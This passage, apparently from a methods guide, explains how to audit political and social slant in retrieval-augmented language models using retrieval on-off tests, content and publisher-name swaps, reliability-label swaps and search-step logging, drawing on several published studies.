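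One question was about the role government should play in the move to renewable energy. The original retriever returned a passage calling for government purchasing to support clean energy, and Llama 8B chose the answer favouring public investment. An altered retriever returned a passage about Republican support for free markets in energy, and Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer. Gemma 9B was given the same passage and still chose public investment.

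Kim and colleagues describe the overall pattern with an equation:

R = sE + L + error

R is the slant of the answers with retrieval, E is the slant of the retrieved documents, and L is the closed-book slant. The sensitivity, s, is how far the answers move for each unit of change in the documents. If s is 0.5 and the documents move 0.2 to the right, the answers move 0.1 to the right. The error term covers everything else, such as documents that are irrelevant or badly written.

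For every model, the slant of the answers rose roughly linearly with the slant of the documents. This also held with a second retriever and with different corpora, although the second retriever changed the slopes somewhat. All six models' answers tracked the documents closely on gender but generally less closely on politics, where the models also differed more from one another. A model with a strong closed-book slant could still be sensitive to its documents. Mistral, for example, scored -0.81 on politics without documents but was more sensitive to them than either Gemma model, both of which started near zero. However, Qwen 2 7B, which the researchers tested separately, had such a strong political slant and such low sensitivity that changing the retriever could not bring the slant of its answers to zero.

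### Why subtraction misleads

On politics, Llama 405B scored -0.81 without documents and -0.47 with them, a change of +0.34. The documents leaned left, at -0.43, and when Kim and colleagues changed the retriever, the answers reached zero at a document slant of only 0.04. An auditor who relied on the subtraction alone might wrongly conclude that the documents leaned right and that the remaining -0.47 was the model's own slant.

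The paper plots a fitted line for each model but doesn't print the slopes. Two published results per model are enough for a rough calculation: the scores with the original retriever, and the document slant at which the answers reach zero. For Llama 405B, this gives

slope = (0 - (-0.47)) / (0.04 - (-0.43)) = 0.47 / 0.47 = 1.0

intercept = 0 - (1.0 × 0.04) = -0.04.

The intercept is the estimated score when the documents are neutral. A model that scored -0.81 without retrieval would therefore score about -0.04 after reading neutral documents, so almost all of the -0.47 follows the slant of the documents.

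The same calculation for all six models on the political questions gives these results:

| Model | No documents | With retrieval | Change | Estimated slope | Estimated score with neutral documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | -0.81 | -0.47 | +0.34 | 1.00 | -0.04 |
| Llama 70B | -0.89 | -0.50 | +0.39 | 0.93 | -0.10 |
| Llama 8B | -0.85 | -0.50 | +0.35 | 0.60 | -0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | -0.81 | -0.52 | +0.29 | 0.54 | -0.29 |
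| Gemma 9B | -0.14 | -0.25 | -0.11 | 0.29 | -0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | -0.02 | -0.02 | 0.10 | +0.02 |

Turning retrieval on and off doesn't distinguish Llama 405B from Llama 8B, because the two models score about the same as each other both with and without documents. But with neutral documents, Llama 8B would keep a slant of about -0.24, six times that of Llama 405B. Better sources would probably fix most of Llama 405B's slant but only about half of Llama 8B's. Gemma 27B's slant hardly changes, whichever documents it is given.

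These slopes are estimates. They match the paper's description of its fitted lines, in which Llama 405B is more sensitive than Llama 8B and the Gemma models are the least sensitive. But the paper also describes sensitivity on politics as low overall, which is hard to reconcile with a slope of 1.0. The original retriever's result may not lie exactly on the line fitted to the altered retrievers.

Errors in scoring the documents could also distort the slopes. A judge model rated the documents' politics, while the political answers came with known labels. If the judge's ratings shrank the differences between documents to 60% of their true size, as in the earlier example, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as 1.0. On a sample of 100 documents, the judge's ratings matched human ratings 60% of the time, and the human raters matched each other 64% of the time.

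The equation can mislead readers who treat the error term as small. Without that term, it would predict a score of -0.43 - 0.81 = -1.24 for Llama 405B, which is below the lowest possible score. The error has to be about +0.77 for the equation to hold, and it mostly represents closed-book slant that disappears when the model is given something to read.

A weighted average, R ≈ sE + (1 - s)L, works better for the political results. Under this formula, a model that relies more on its documents relies less on its closed-book slant. With the estimated slopes, it comes within about 0.10 of every model's political score. The formula fails on gender. The estimated slopes there run from 0.83 to 1.12, which should leave little weight on closed-book slant, but the models would still keep between about half and three quarters of that slant with neutral documents. One possible reason is that some documents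 that score zero on gender mention nobody who fits the question, so the model would have to supply a name from memory.

The gender results also show that a difference near zero can be misleading. Mistral scored -0.67 without documents and -0.66 with them, so an on-off test would suggest that retrieval had no effect. But its estimated slope was 1.05, meaning that its slant changed about one for one with the slant of the documents when the retriever changed. The original documents happened to give it nearly the same slant it had without them.

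An on-off comparison can show how much a system's slant changes when it has its usual documents instead of none, which is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to offer search. If the auditor also tests the system with irrelevant documents, the comparison can show how much of the change depends on what the usual documents contain. It can't show which way those documents lean or how much slant would remain with balanced ones, and a difference of zero doesn't rule out an influence. To answer those questions, the auditor has to change the documents as well as remove them.

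### A newer test of national slant

The models in Kim and colleagues' study are more than two years old, and they answered with a single name or letter. Current models may be more or less sensitive to documents than those were, especially when they write longer answers.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on questions from real users, with and without web search. One measure was how often answers assumed a US setting when the question gave no sign of a country. Overall, this share rose from 9.13% without search to 13.13% with it, but Gemini made the assumption significantly less often with search. An auditor who averaged the three models would miss that search can have opposite effects on different systems.

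The study found no significant improvement for GPT or Claude with search, but it tested only for reductions, so it could not have detected an increase. An auditor who doesn't know which way retrieval will shift the answers should test for changes in both directions.

Ceron and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 used far fewer websites than the other models. For factual questions, it used 802 sites, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude. But they didn't measure how many retrieved pages assumed a US setting. The increase could have come from American pages or from how the models used pages in general, and the on-off test can't separate these explanations.

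### Social bias before and after retrieval

*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) compared models before and after retrieval on more than 13 types of social bias, including age, disability, race and religion. In the main test, Llama-3-8B filled a blank in a sentence with either a word that matched a stereotype or an alternative. For "The chess player was...", the stereotyped word was "Asian" and the alternative was "Hispanic".

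The score for each sentence is

bias = max(0, log P(stereotyped word) - log P(alternative)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. With natural logarithms, a stereotyped word that is ten times as likely as the alternative scores about 2.3. If the alternative is more likely, the score is 0. The test therefore measures how strongly a model favours stereotypes, but it gives no credit for favouring the opposite.

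The average score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and to 2.31 with five from a large web crawl. Scores fell for nine of the ten types of bias in this test, but the score for socioeconomic bias rose from 2.07 to about 2.5.

Parihar and Cheng think the variety of outside material counteracts stereotypes. That may be right, but the prompts with documents also told the model to base its choice on them, and any extra text might have made the model less sure of its choice. This simpler explanation would account for the lower score, because less certainty brings the two probabilities closer together. It also fits the nearly identical results for Wikipedia and the web crawl. A run with irrelevant documents would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

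Whether retrieval reduced bias also depended on the model and the test. On the same sentences, Mistral-7B's average bias rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and to 1.56 with the web crawl. Its disability score rose from 1.64 to 2.22 with Wikipedia and to 2.37 with the web crawl. But on a separate test of conversational replies, Mistral's overall score fell from 0.48 to 0.41 with both collections.

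Step-by-step reasoning reversed the result for Llama-3-8B. The researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing a word, and the average scores were as follows:

| How the model answered | No documents | Wikipedia | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Reasoning made little difference to the bias score without documents, but raised it by more than 1 with them. Retrieval reduced bias when the model answered directly and increased it when the model reasoned first, so it makes no sense here to report a single effect of retrieval without saying how the model answered.

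Parihar and Cheng suggest that writing out an explanation allows the model to justify a stereotype. In a smaller check, about 75% of the words in the explanations came from the retrieved documents. That suggests the model used the documents when it reasoned, but shared words are weak evidence that it took its stereotypes from them. The reasoning prompt also asked the model to cite documents, so reasoning was not the only change. The researchers ran each test only once, so some smaller differences may be random.

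Many current models reason before answering, often by default. An auditor should use the reasoning setting that the product's users get, and keep it the same with retrieval on and off. If users can choose the setting, the auditor should repeat the comparison under each one.

### Comparing search with documents chosen in advance

When retrieval produces poor answers, the model may have received bad documents or misread good ones. A further run with documents chosen in advance can help tell which. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study accuracy, but the design would also work for slant.

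The researchers asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking website PolitiFact, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They compared the models with search on 6,137 claims. The models answered without search, with web search, or with summaries of PolitiFact articles that the researchers had collected. The researchers scored the answers with macro F1, which combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of claims deserving that label that it finds. The score runs from 0 to 1 and weights all six labels equally.

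The version of GPT-4o with search scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version, and adding the summaries raised its score by another 0.16. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with search than without it, but adding the summaries raised its score by 0.60. Gemini could therefore use good documents it was given. Its problem seems to have been finding or using web pages. When it had search but no summaries, it gave a web address in only 14 of its answers.

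Google's results isolate the effect of search better than OpenAI's. Google's search was a setting on the same model, so DeVerna and colleagues could turn it on and off. OpenAI offered its search versions as separate models, so the gain of 0.50 may come partly from differences in training.

The summaries also made the task much easier because they included PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries a model received contained the right one 98% of the time, so a high score may show only that the model found and copied the verdict. In a slant audit, the chosen documents should present evidence and arguments for both sides without telling the model which answer to pick.

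DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT search models tended to cite left-leaning sites, even when PolitiFact was left out. They judged each site's lean by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter. But they didn't measure whether the models' verdicts favoured either party, so the citations don't show that the verdicts were slanted. To find out, an auditor would have to score the verdicts for slant and see whether they changed when the model read right-leaning sources on the same claims.

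## Replacing the sources, first their content and then their names

A retrieved article adds its text, and usually its publisher's name, to the prompt, and either could slant the answer. Source substitution separates their effects by changing one while keeping the other, the question, the instructions and the model the same. A content swap replaces the articles' text with that of matched articles from the other side of the argument, while a name swap keeps the text and changes the publishers' names.

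### What a content swap measures

Suppose the news assistant in the minimum-wage example scores -0.85 when it reads only articles that stress benefits to workers, and +0.75 when it reads matched articles that stress costs to business. Half the difference between these scores, 0.80, is the effect of the content. The midpoint, -0.05, estimates the assistant's slant under balanced sources and agrees with its score on the fixed balanced set.

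Both runs include documents of the same length and kind. This avoids the main problem with turning retrieval off, which is that the mere presence of text can change the score.

But the midpoint is reliable only if the two sets of articles are well matched. If the articles on costs are better written or cite stronger studies, they will influence the model's answers more than the others do. The midpoint will then move to the right, and the auditor may blame the model for a difference between the articles.

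### Matching the two sides

Both articles have to contain an answer to the question, as Lai and colleagues required of theirs. Otherwise, a model might follow the left-leaning article only because the right-leaning one contains no answer.

Real articles about the same event also overlap a lot. Lai and colleagues had a model answer each question from one article at a time and split the answers into about 71,400 facts. About 47,000 appeared on more than one side, and only about 5,200 appeared on a single side and counted as slanted. Swapping one real article for another may therefore change little of the slanted content, so even a small shift in the answers could mean that the model responded strongly to what did change.

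Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, checked more thoroughly than most that their left- and right-leaning news passages were well matched. They collected 1,340 pairs, each about the same event, and the average length was almost the same on both sides. Three people compared the passages for a random sample of 50 questions and found them equally relevant in 94% of cases. Six search methods also gave the two sides nearly the same relevance scores. But none of these checks shows that the passages on each side are equally well argued.

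The strength of the evidence is the hardest thing to match. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, and it opposed the law every time. When they gave it three arguments against the law and one in favour, it opposed the law in just 6.7% of its answers. We can't tell from the number of arguments whether the one in favour was much better than the other three, or whether the model already favoured the law and one supporting argument was enough.

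An auditor could remove the publishers' names, ask people from both parties to rate the strength of each article, and then pair articles with similar ratings. Another option is to write two reports of the same invented study, with the same method and sample size, and change only one word, so that youth employment fell by 3% in one and rose by 3% in the other. Readers may still find one result more plausible than the other.

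### Why invented or very recent events help

Mirror images work badly when the model already knows the facts. If an auditor takes a real report that predicts 500,000 lost jobs and changes the figure to 50,000, the model may remember the original and discount the altered version. The auditor would then underestimate how much the model relies on the documents it retrieves. A model that knows the event can also fill in details that the articles leave out.

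Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by using invented people, buildings and organisations. The study used 7,440 pairs of tables. The two tables in each pair described the same invented person or thing but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Using tables also removed differences in writing style, which are hard to control in news articles.

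Dai and colleagues used news from 2024 because most models at the time had finished training before it was published. Current models have probably seen those articles, so an auditor needs news from after the tested model's training cutoff and has to keep live search off during the test.

Even when an event is new, a model already has associations with the politicians and parties involved. Invented cases remove many of these associations, which makes the test cleaner but also removes possible causes of a political slant. It's probably worth testing some of each.

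### Rotating the order

Models often favour a document because of where it sits in the prompt. With two documents, the solution is to run both orders, as Dai and colleagues did. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so Song and colleagues rotated their lists instead. After each run, the top document moves to the bottom and the others move up a place, so that after ten runs each document has appeared once in every position. But rotation mostly leaves each document with the same neighbours. If a document looks weak next to the one before it, it will look weak in nearly every run, so some random shuffling is useful as well.

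The order of the documents can also hide a model's preference among sources. A model that always picks the first document will look neutral once the auditor averages over both orders. Schuster and colleagues found that models that chose more by position tended to show weaker preferences among sources. The auditor should look at the results for each order before averaging them.

The number of documents on each side should also stay fixed. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse a model's preference for the more trusted source.

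### Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped documents

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) swapped the content of the sources using closely matched texts. They took pairs of sentences from existing bias datasets, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive", and put the stereotyped sentences in one collection and the anti-stereotyped ones in another. For each question, the model received the ten most relevant sentences from one of the collections.

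Many of the questions had no answer. In one example, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman were late, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

100 × (stereotyped answers - counter-stereotyped answers) / all questions,

so a model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and so does one that guesses evenly in both directions.

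On gender questions of this kind, all 16 models scored higher with the stereotyped collection than with the anti-stereotyped one. The gap ranged from 3.7 to 28.0 points and averaged about 13.6. Here are five of the models:

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | -2.83 | 6.30 | -10.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (instruction-tuned) | -2.38 | 4.61 | -8.43 |
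| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 4.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (instruction-tuned) | -0.45 | 12.21 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 4.81 |

Compared with having no documents, the stereotyped collection raised every model's score. The anti-stereotyped collection lowered the score in 13 models and raised it slightly in the other three, including o4-mini. A likely explanation for the increases is that any sentences about gender, even ones that contradict the stereotype, made these three models guess more often instead of answering "unknown", and their guesses leaned toward the stereotype.

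Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to decide when to retrieve documents and to criticise what it found, a method called Self-RAG. It scored 7.0 without documents, 17.6 with the stereotyped collection and 16.5 with the anti-stereotyped one. Most of the rise came from having documents about gender, whichever way they leaned. Testing only the stereotyped collection would have made it look as if the model had picked up stereotypes from the documents.

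Clear evidence in the question weakened the effect. When the question also said who was running the meeting and who was taking notes, the average gap on gender between the two collections fell to about 8.5 points, and for o4-mini it fell from 4.9 to 0.5. The score in this version compares the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype with its accuracy when it doesn't. Policy questions seldom include information that settles the answer so clearly, so they may be closer to the ambiguous version.

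These documents were much blunter than news articles. Few searches return ten sentences of nothing but prejudice, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary search results.

### How far arguments move a model

Triedman and Shmatikov used more ordinary material, taking 107 disputed issues from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, along with about a thousand human-written arguments for and against. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten that divided the first five most. Each model had to choose a position after reading no arguments, arguments from one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers from both sides. The researchers shuffled the arguments and asked each question in six neutral wordings, 15 times each.

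Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. With three arguments in favour and one against, it supported removal in 93.3% of its answers, but with three against and one in favour, it opposed removal in only 59.4%. A model that looks undecided without documents can therefore still respond more to one side's arguments, although those arguments may simply have been better.

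Most models moved in the direction of the arguments on most issues. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when given no arguments, but mostly stopped declining when given any, even a balanced set. Comparing its answers with and without arguments would therefore partly measure its willingness to answer. Comparing its answers after reading arguments for with those after reading arguments against would avoid this.

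Triedman and Shmatikov summarise the results in an "open-mindedness" score, on which Grok 3 scored highest. The score counts a change only when the model's most common position flips, so a drop from 55% in favour to 45% counts, but a drop from 95% to 55% does not. The change in the slant score is more useful for an audit because it relates directly to sensitivity, the measure from Kim and colleagues' experiments.

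They decline to say whether openness is good, noting that this depends on the issue and on whether the user agrees with the arguments. People who use a search assistant presumably want it to respond to what it reads. But the same openness lets anyone who can get a persuasive page into the search results change the answer, as Triedman and Shmatikov also warn. A large content effect therefore means that the slant of the answers depends heavily on who chooses the documents and how, which is not a fault in itself.

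### Keeping the text and changing the name

Dai and colleagues gave five models a question with two matched passages, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and asked for an answer with citations. They scored the citations as

100 × (left citations - right citations) / (left citations + right citations).

All five models cited the left-leaning passage more often, with scores from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. A score of 10.6 means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning passage.

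When the researchers removed the outlets' names, most of this preference disappeared, though a slight lean to the left remained. They then swapped the names, so that the left-leaning passage carried the right-leaning outlet's name and vice versa. The preference nearly reversed, because the models responded more to the names than to the text.

These three runs are enough to estimate both effects. If the text contributes c to the score and the names contribute n, then

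true names: c + n

no names: c

swapped names: c - n.

If a model scores +9, +2 and -5, then c is 2 and n is 7, so names account for most of the preference. As a check on the equations, adding the true names should move the score about as far as adding swapped names, but in the opposite direction. In Dai and colleagues' results, the two shifts were nearly equal in size.

A further test helps explain why names had so much influence. The models could identify political leaning much better from an outlet's name than from a passage's text. From the text alone, even the best model, GPT-4o, correctly labeled passages as left or right only 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. From the outlet's name alone, it was correct 99.8% of the time.

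Khan and colleagues got a similar result on 3,855 news events. When they swapped the outlets' names, several of the larger models became more likely to choose the right-leaning story if it carried a left or centre outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left and centre content. Dai and colleagues also found that instructions to avoid bias made their models cite left-leaning sources more.

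These studies measured what the models cited or selected, which may not match the slant of what they wrote. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labelled each document as written by a human or by a language model, and then swapped the labels. In one test with Llama 3, the documents that answered the questions came from humans and the irrelevant ones from a model. Swapping the labels changed the model's citations much more than its answers. The share of citations that went to documents that answered the question fell from 59.9% to 44.8%, while the share of correct answers fell from 79.0% to 76.2%.

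So an auditor should also score the answers. Suppose the balanced set on which the news assistant scored -0.05 had no outlet names, and the assistant scores -0.25 with the true names and +0.15 with swapped names. By the same equations, the names contribute -0.20 and everything else -0.05. Slant under balanced sources can therefore depend on whether the sources carry names, so the auditor should report it with and without names.

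Abolghasemi and colleagues also distinguish between reacting to labels and favouring one of them. They measure reaction as the average size of the change in citation quality when labels appear, ignoring its direction, and bias as the average difference between true and swapped labels, keeping its sign. A model could react strongly on many questions without favouring either label overall. The measure of reaction needs the same correction for random variation as the Princeton group's test of memory.

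### Four presentations of each pair

Song and colleagues used a stricter design for search agents that choose products, hotels and academic papers. They had already worked out which websites each model preferred or avoided. For the swap, they paired an item from a preferred site with an item from an avoided site, choosing items that met the same requirements. They then showed the model the pair four times, changing the order and the names:

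| Presentation | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item A, preferred name | Item B, avoided name |
| 2 | Item B, avoided name | Item A, preferred name |
| 3 | Item A, avoided name | Item B, preferred name |
| 4 | Item B, preferred name | Item A, avoided name |

A model that always chooses item A, or always chooses the first item listed, will pick the preferred name twice and the avoided name twice. Only a model that responds to the names themselves will pick one of them more often.

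All 12 models chose the preferred name more often in all three kinds of search. The two names' shares of the choices differed by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers, though a few of the smaller hotel differences were too small to be sure of. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest difference, choosing the product with the preferred name about 82% of the time. These agents were not choosing news, so the differences may not be the same size for political questions, but the same four presentations would work for a pair of articles.

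Song and colleagues also compared results with the source's identity hidden and shown. Restoring the web address alone produced most of the difference, and restoring names in the text usually added little. If an auditor deletes "Fox News" from the top of an article but leaves the link in place, the link still identifies the outlet. Bylines and phrases such as "told this newspaper" can also reveal the outlet.

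The form of the name also matters. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. The auditor should therefore test names in the form the product uses.

### Why the effect belongs to the model

A name effect appears only when retrieval is on, but it comes from the model rather than the documents. A name swap leaves the texts unchanged, and different models respond differently to the same names. In Khan and colleagues' tests, several small models chose about equally among outlets, while larger models from the same companies did not. If an operator replaced a model that had a strong preference with one that had none, the effect would disappear without any change to the documents.

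In the coconut cake example from the discussion of causes, Suzy falls ill only when she eats coconut, but the allergy is hers, because other people can eat the same cake. A closed-book test of a model is like examining Suzy on a day when she has eaten no cake. The test can't reveal a preference among publishers because it gives the model no publishers to choose between.

Training can create this kind of preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 choices between two products, always rewarding them for choosing the one that better met the request. Each product carried an invented shop name, and in one version of the training, a particular shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the two products were equally good. When the shop had the better product only 20% of the time in training, they chose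 it in 25% to 29% of such cases. Although the reward didn't depend on the shop name, the models had learned to use it as a sign of quality, and they kept doing so when the products were equally good.

An operator could also remove a name effect by hiding the publishers' names, so the model doesn't produce it alone. But correcting the articles or finding better ones from the same publishers wouldn't remove it. In that sense, the effect is part of the slant the model adds, even though a test that turns retrieval on and off would count it as an effect of retrieval.

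### Swapping reliability labels

Some systems give each source a reliability rating for the model to use. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of changing only these ratings. Their test, TRUSTSWAP, gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a label such as HIGH or LOW. The model reports whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, along with its confidence and whether it needs to search further. The researchers then swap the HIGH and LOW labels and run the model again.

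They argue that the verdict should depend on what the evidence contains, while the labels should affect only confidence and the decision to search. Confidence and search requests each moved in the expected direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the verdicts changed too. Among cases where the model was confident before or after the swap, 4% to 23% of verdicts changed for Qwen3 models, and 16% to 50% for Veri-R1, a model that other researchers had trained to check facts.

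Most of these changes were between a definite verdict and "not enough information". In one case, a model accepted a claim that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members, based on figures from the agency's own website. After the website's label changed from HIGH to LOW, the model instead output a request to search again, citing a lack of evidence. Su and colleagues accept that a system could reasonably decline to answer when it has only unreliable sources, so they count such changes separately.

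Complete reversals, which made up between 13% and 40% of the changed verdicts in the main test, are harder to defend. For one of the models, about three quarters of the reversals occurred when the swap had lowered every HIGH label and there was no LOW source to raise. Doubting all the evidence equally is a reason to be less sure of a conclusion, but not to adopt the opposite one.

When the prompt stated the rule, the number of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because models declined to answer more often. This was partly because the prompt also advised them to search further rather than commit when only low-trust evidence was available. Su and colleagues separate reversals from refusals for this reason, and an auditor who swaps news outlets' names should do the same.

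### Is it a bias to trust a publisher's record?

A defender of the model could reply that names carry information about reliability. Suppose that outlet A has been right on 95% of disputed facts and outlet B on 80%, and a reader who knows nothing else sees them contradict each other about a new fact. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is right and B is wrong is proportional to 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%. A reader who believed A because of its name would be reasoning well, even though swapping the names would have a large effect on that reader's answers.

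This objection is correct, though limited. Swapping names shows that the model relies on them, but it doesn't show that the reliance is a mistake. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable. Dai and colleagues worry that removing names from a live product would make it more likely to cite unreliable sources, so hiding names works better as a test than as a remedy.

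But the calculation is about sources that contradict each other on a fact, and slanted sources often don't. One outlet could report only the poverty figure from the official study of a $10.10 minimum wage, and another only the job losses, and both would be accurate. Even if one outlet has a better record for accuracy, that gives a model little reason to include its figure and leave out the other's.

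Some of the models' preferences look like sensible judgements of reliability. The 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, even though all the sources were invented. Khan and colleagues found that models recommending papers chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health research but only 19% of the time for computer vision. Models can also rely on names when facts are missing. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to two product listings that had lacked one, all five models they tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

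Other preferences are harder to justify. Models in Khan and colleagues' study often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date. *Source framing* experiments change the supposed author of a text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than when it attributed them to "a person", although nationality does not show how accurate someone has been. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim can overturn a model's preference for one source over another, so the model is probably not weighing reliability very carefully.

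If more of the outlets that the models associate with quality lean left, Dai and colleagues' experiment can't be used to separate a preference for those outlets from a preference for the left. An auditor could separate the two by pairing outlets that have similar accuracy records but opposite politics. If swapping their names still changes the answers, accuracy doesn't explain the change. Pairs with similar politics but different accuracy records would show how much the model responds to reliability. Both tests need accuracy ratings that people on each side accept, and getting them may be the hardest part. Su and colleagues had to assemble their labels from a media-rating website, a hand-made list and rules about web domains.

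### Reading the two swaps together

The two swaps have four possible outcomes:

| Content swap changes the slant? | Name swap changes the slant? | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answers follow what the documents contain. If the answers users get are slanted, the auditor should find out why the system retrieved those documents. |
| No | Yes | The model responds to who published a text more than to what it contains. More articles from the same publishers will change little. |
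| Yes | Yes | Both contribute. The auditor should test every combination of text and name, because a trusted name may strengthen the text it is attached to. |
| No | No | The slant probably comes from training or instructions, unless the model ignored the documents or the test was too small. |

Testing every combination of content and name matters because a name can have a large effect that averages to zero. Suppose the news assistant reads one article at a time and gives more weight to outlet A than to outlet B. After an article about benefits, its answer scores -0.80 under A's name and -0.50 under B's. After an article about costs, the scores are +0.80 and +0.50. Both names average 0 over the two articles, so the averages hide the name's effect. That effect matters if A publishes mostly about benefits and B mostly about costs, because the assistant's answers will then score near -0.80 after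 it reads A and only near +0.50 after it reads B.

If neither swap changes anything, the auditor should check that the model read the documents, for instance by asking about a detail found only in them, such as the name of an invented town. A small test can also miss a real effect. With 30 questions, the detection limit is again about 0.31, so the auditor would probably catch the 0.40 change in the assistant's scores between true and swapped names, but could easily miss the 0.20 change between true names and no names.

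## Finding out why those sources were retrieved

Source substitution shows how a model responds to the documents it reads, but not why the system fetched them. If a news assistant reads mostly articles about job losses, there may be few articles of any other kind, the search engine may rank those articles first, or the model may have searched specifically for them. An auditor can tell these causes apart by measuring the slant at each step of the search.

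### Comparing four sets of pages

For each question, the auditor records the queries the model wrote, the pages the search engine returned, the pages the model opened and the pages it cited. The auditor also needs a sample of the pages available on the subject, whether or not the search found them. The auditor then uses the same labelling rules to score the slant of each of these four sets of pages.

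Next, the auditor reruns the searches with neutral queries, such as "minimum wage increase effects", to see what the engine returns when the query doesn't favor a side. The auditor should use the same engine and location on the same day, because results change. The auditor should also search with the user's own words, because Tang and colleagues found that a slanted question can produce slanted results even if the model adds nothing.

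In the minimum-wage example, the news assistant opened 200 articles from an evenly split pool, and they scored +0.30. That score shows selection slant but doesn't show where it arose. Suppose that the pool contains 400 articles and that the auditor logs ten results for each of the 100 questions:

| Set of pages | Stress benefits | Stress costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in the pool | 200 | 200 | 0.00 |
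| Returned for neutral queries | 490 | 510 | +0.02 |
| Returned for the model's queries | 360 | 640 | +0.28 |
| Opened by the model | 70 | 130 | +0.30 |
| Cited in the answers | 42 | 78 | +0.30 |

The slant first appears in the returned pages, and only when the model writes the queries. In the log, the model often added words such as "employers" and "labour costs" to its queries, which match articles in the financial press. It then opened and cited articles on each side in about the same proportions as the search returned them. With 200 opened pages, chance alone could move the score by about 0.13 in either direction, so the step from +0.28 to +0.30 is too small to distinguish from chance.

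If the neutral queries had also returned pages scoring +0.28, the auditor would look at the engine's ranking instead. If the returned pages had been balanced but the ones the model opened had been slanted, the likely cause would be how the model chose among the results, perhaps because it tends to pick certain outlets by name.

A model that simply opens the first two results can look as if it prefers one side. If the top two results for each question have an average slant of +0.30 and the other eight average zero, the ten returned pages average +0.06 and the two opened pages average +0.30. The auditor should therefore compare the opened pages with others at the same ranks, or shuffle the results before the model sees them.

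### Estimating what is available

An auditor can count the articles in a company archive, but nobody has a complete list of what the web contains on a subject. Common substitutes are a news aggregator, a database of press coverage, or the pooled results of neutral queries on several search engines. Each of these involves some selection, so an audit of the open web can rarely completely separate the effect of ranking from a shortage of coverage.

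The language of the question also affects which sources are available to retrieve. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, because the figures didn't rise before the election, which is some evidence against a last-minute propaganda campaign. But Russian state media publish mostly in Russian, so even a neutral search would probably return more of their pages in that language. Comparing the citations with the results of neutral searches in each language would show how much the assistants added to these percentages.

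### When a product reveals only its citations

Many products show users the cited pages but hide the queries and the other results. Some developers' APIs return the queries, and an auditor can also connect a model to a search tool that logs everything. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes an audit of this second kind by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who built their own search assistant from GPT-4o and a news API. Findings from such a setup may not apply to the commercial product.

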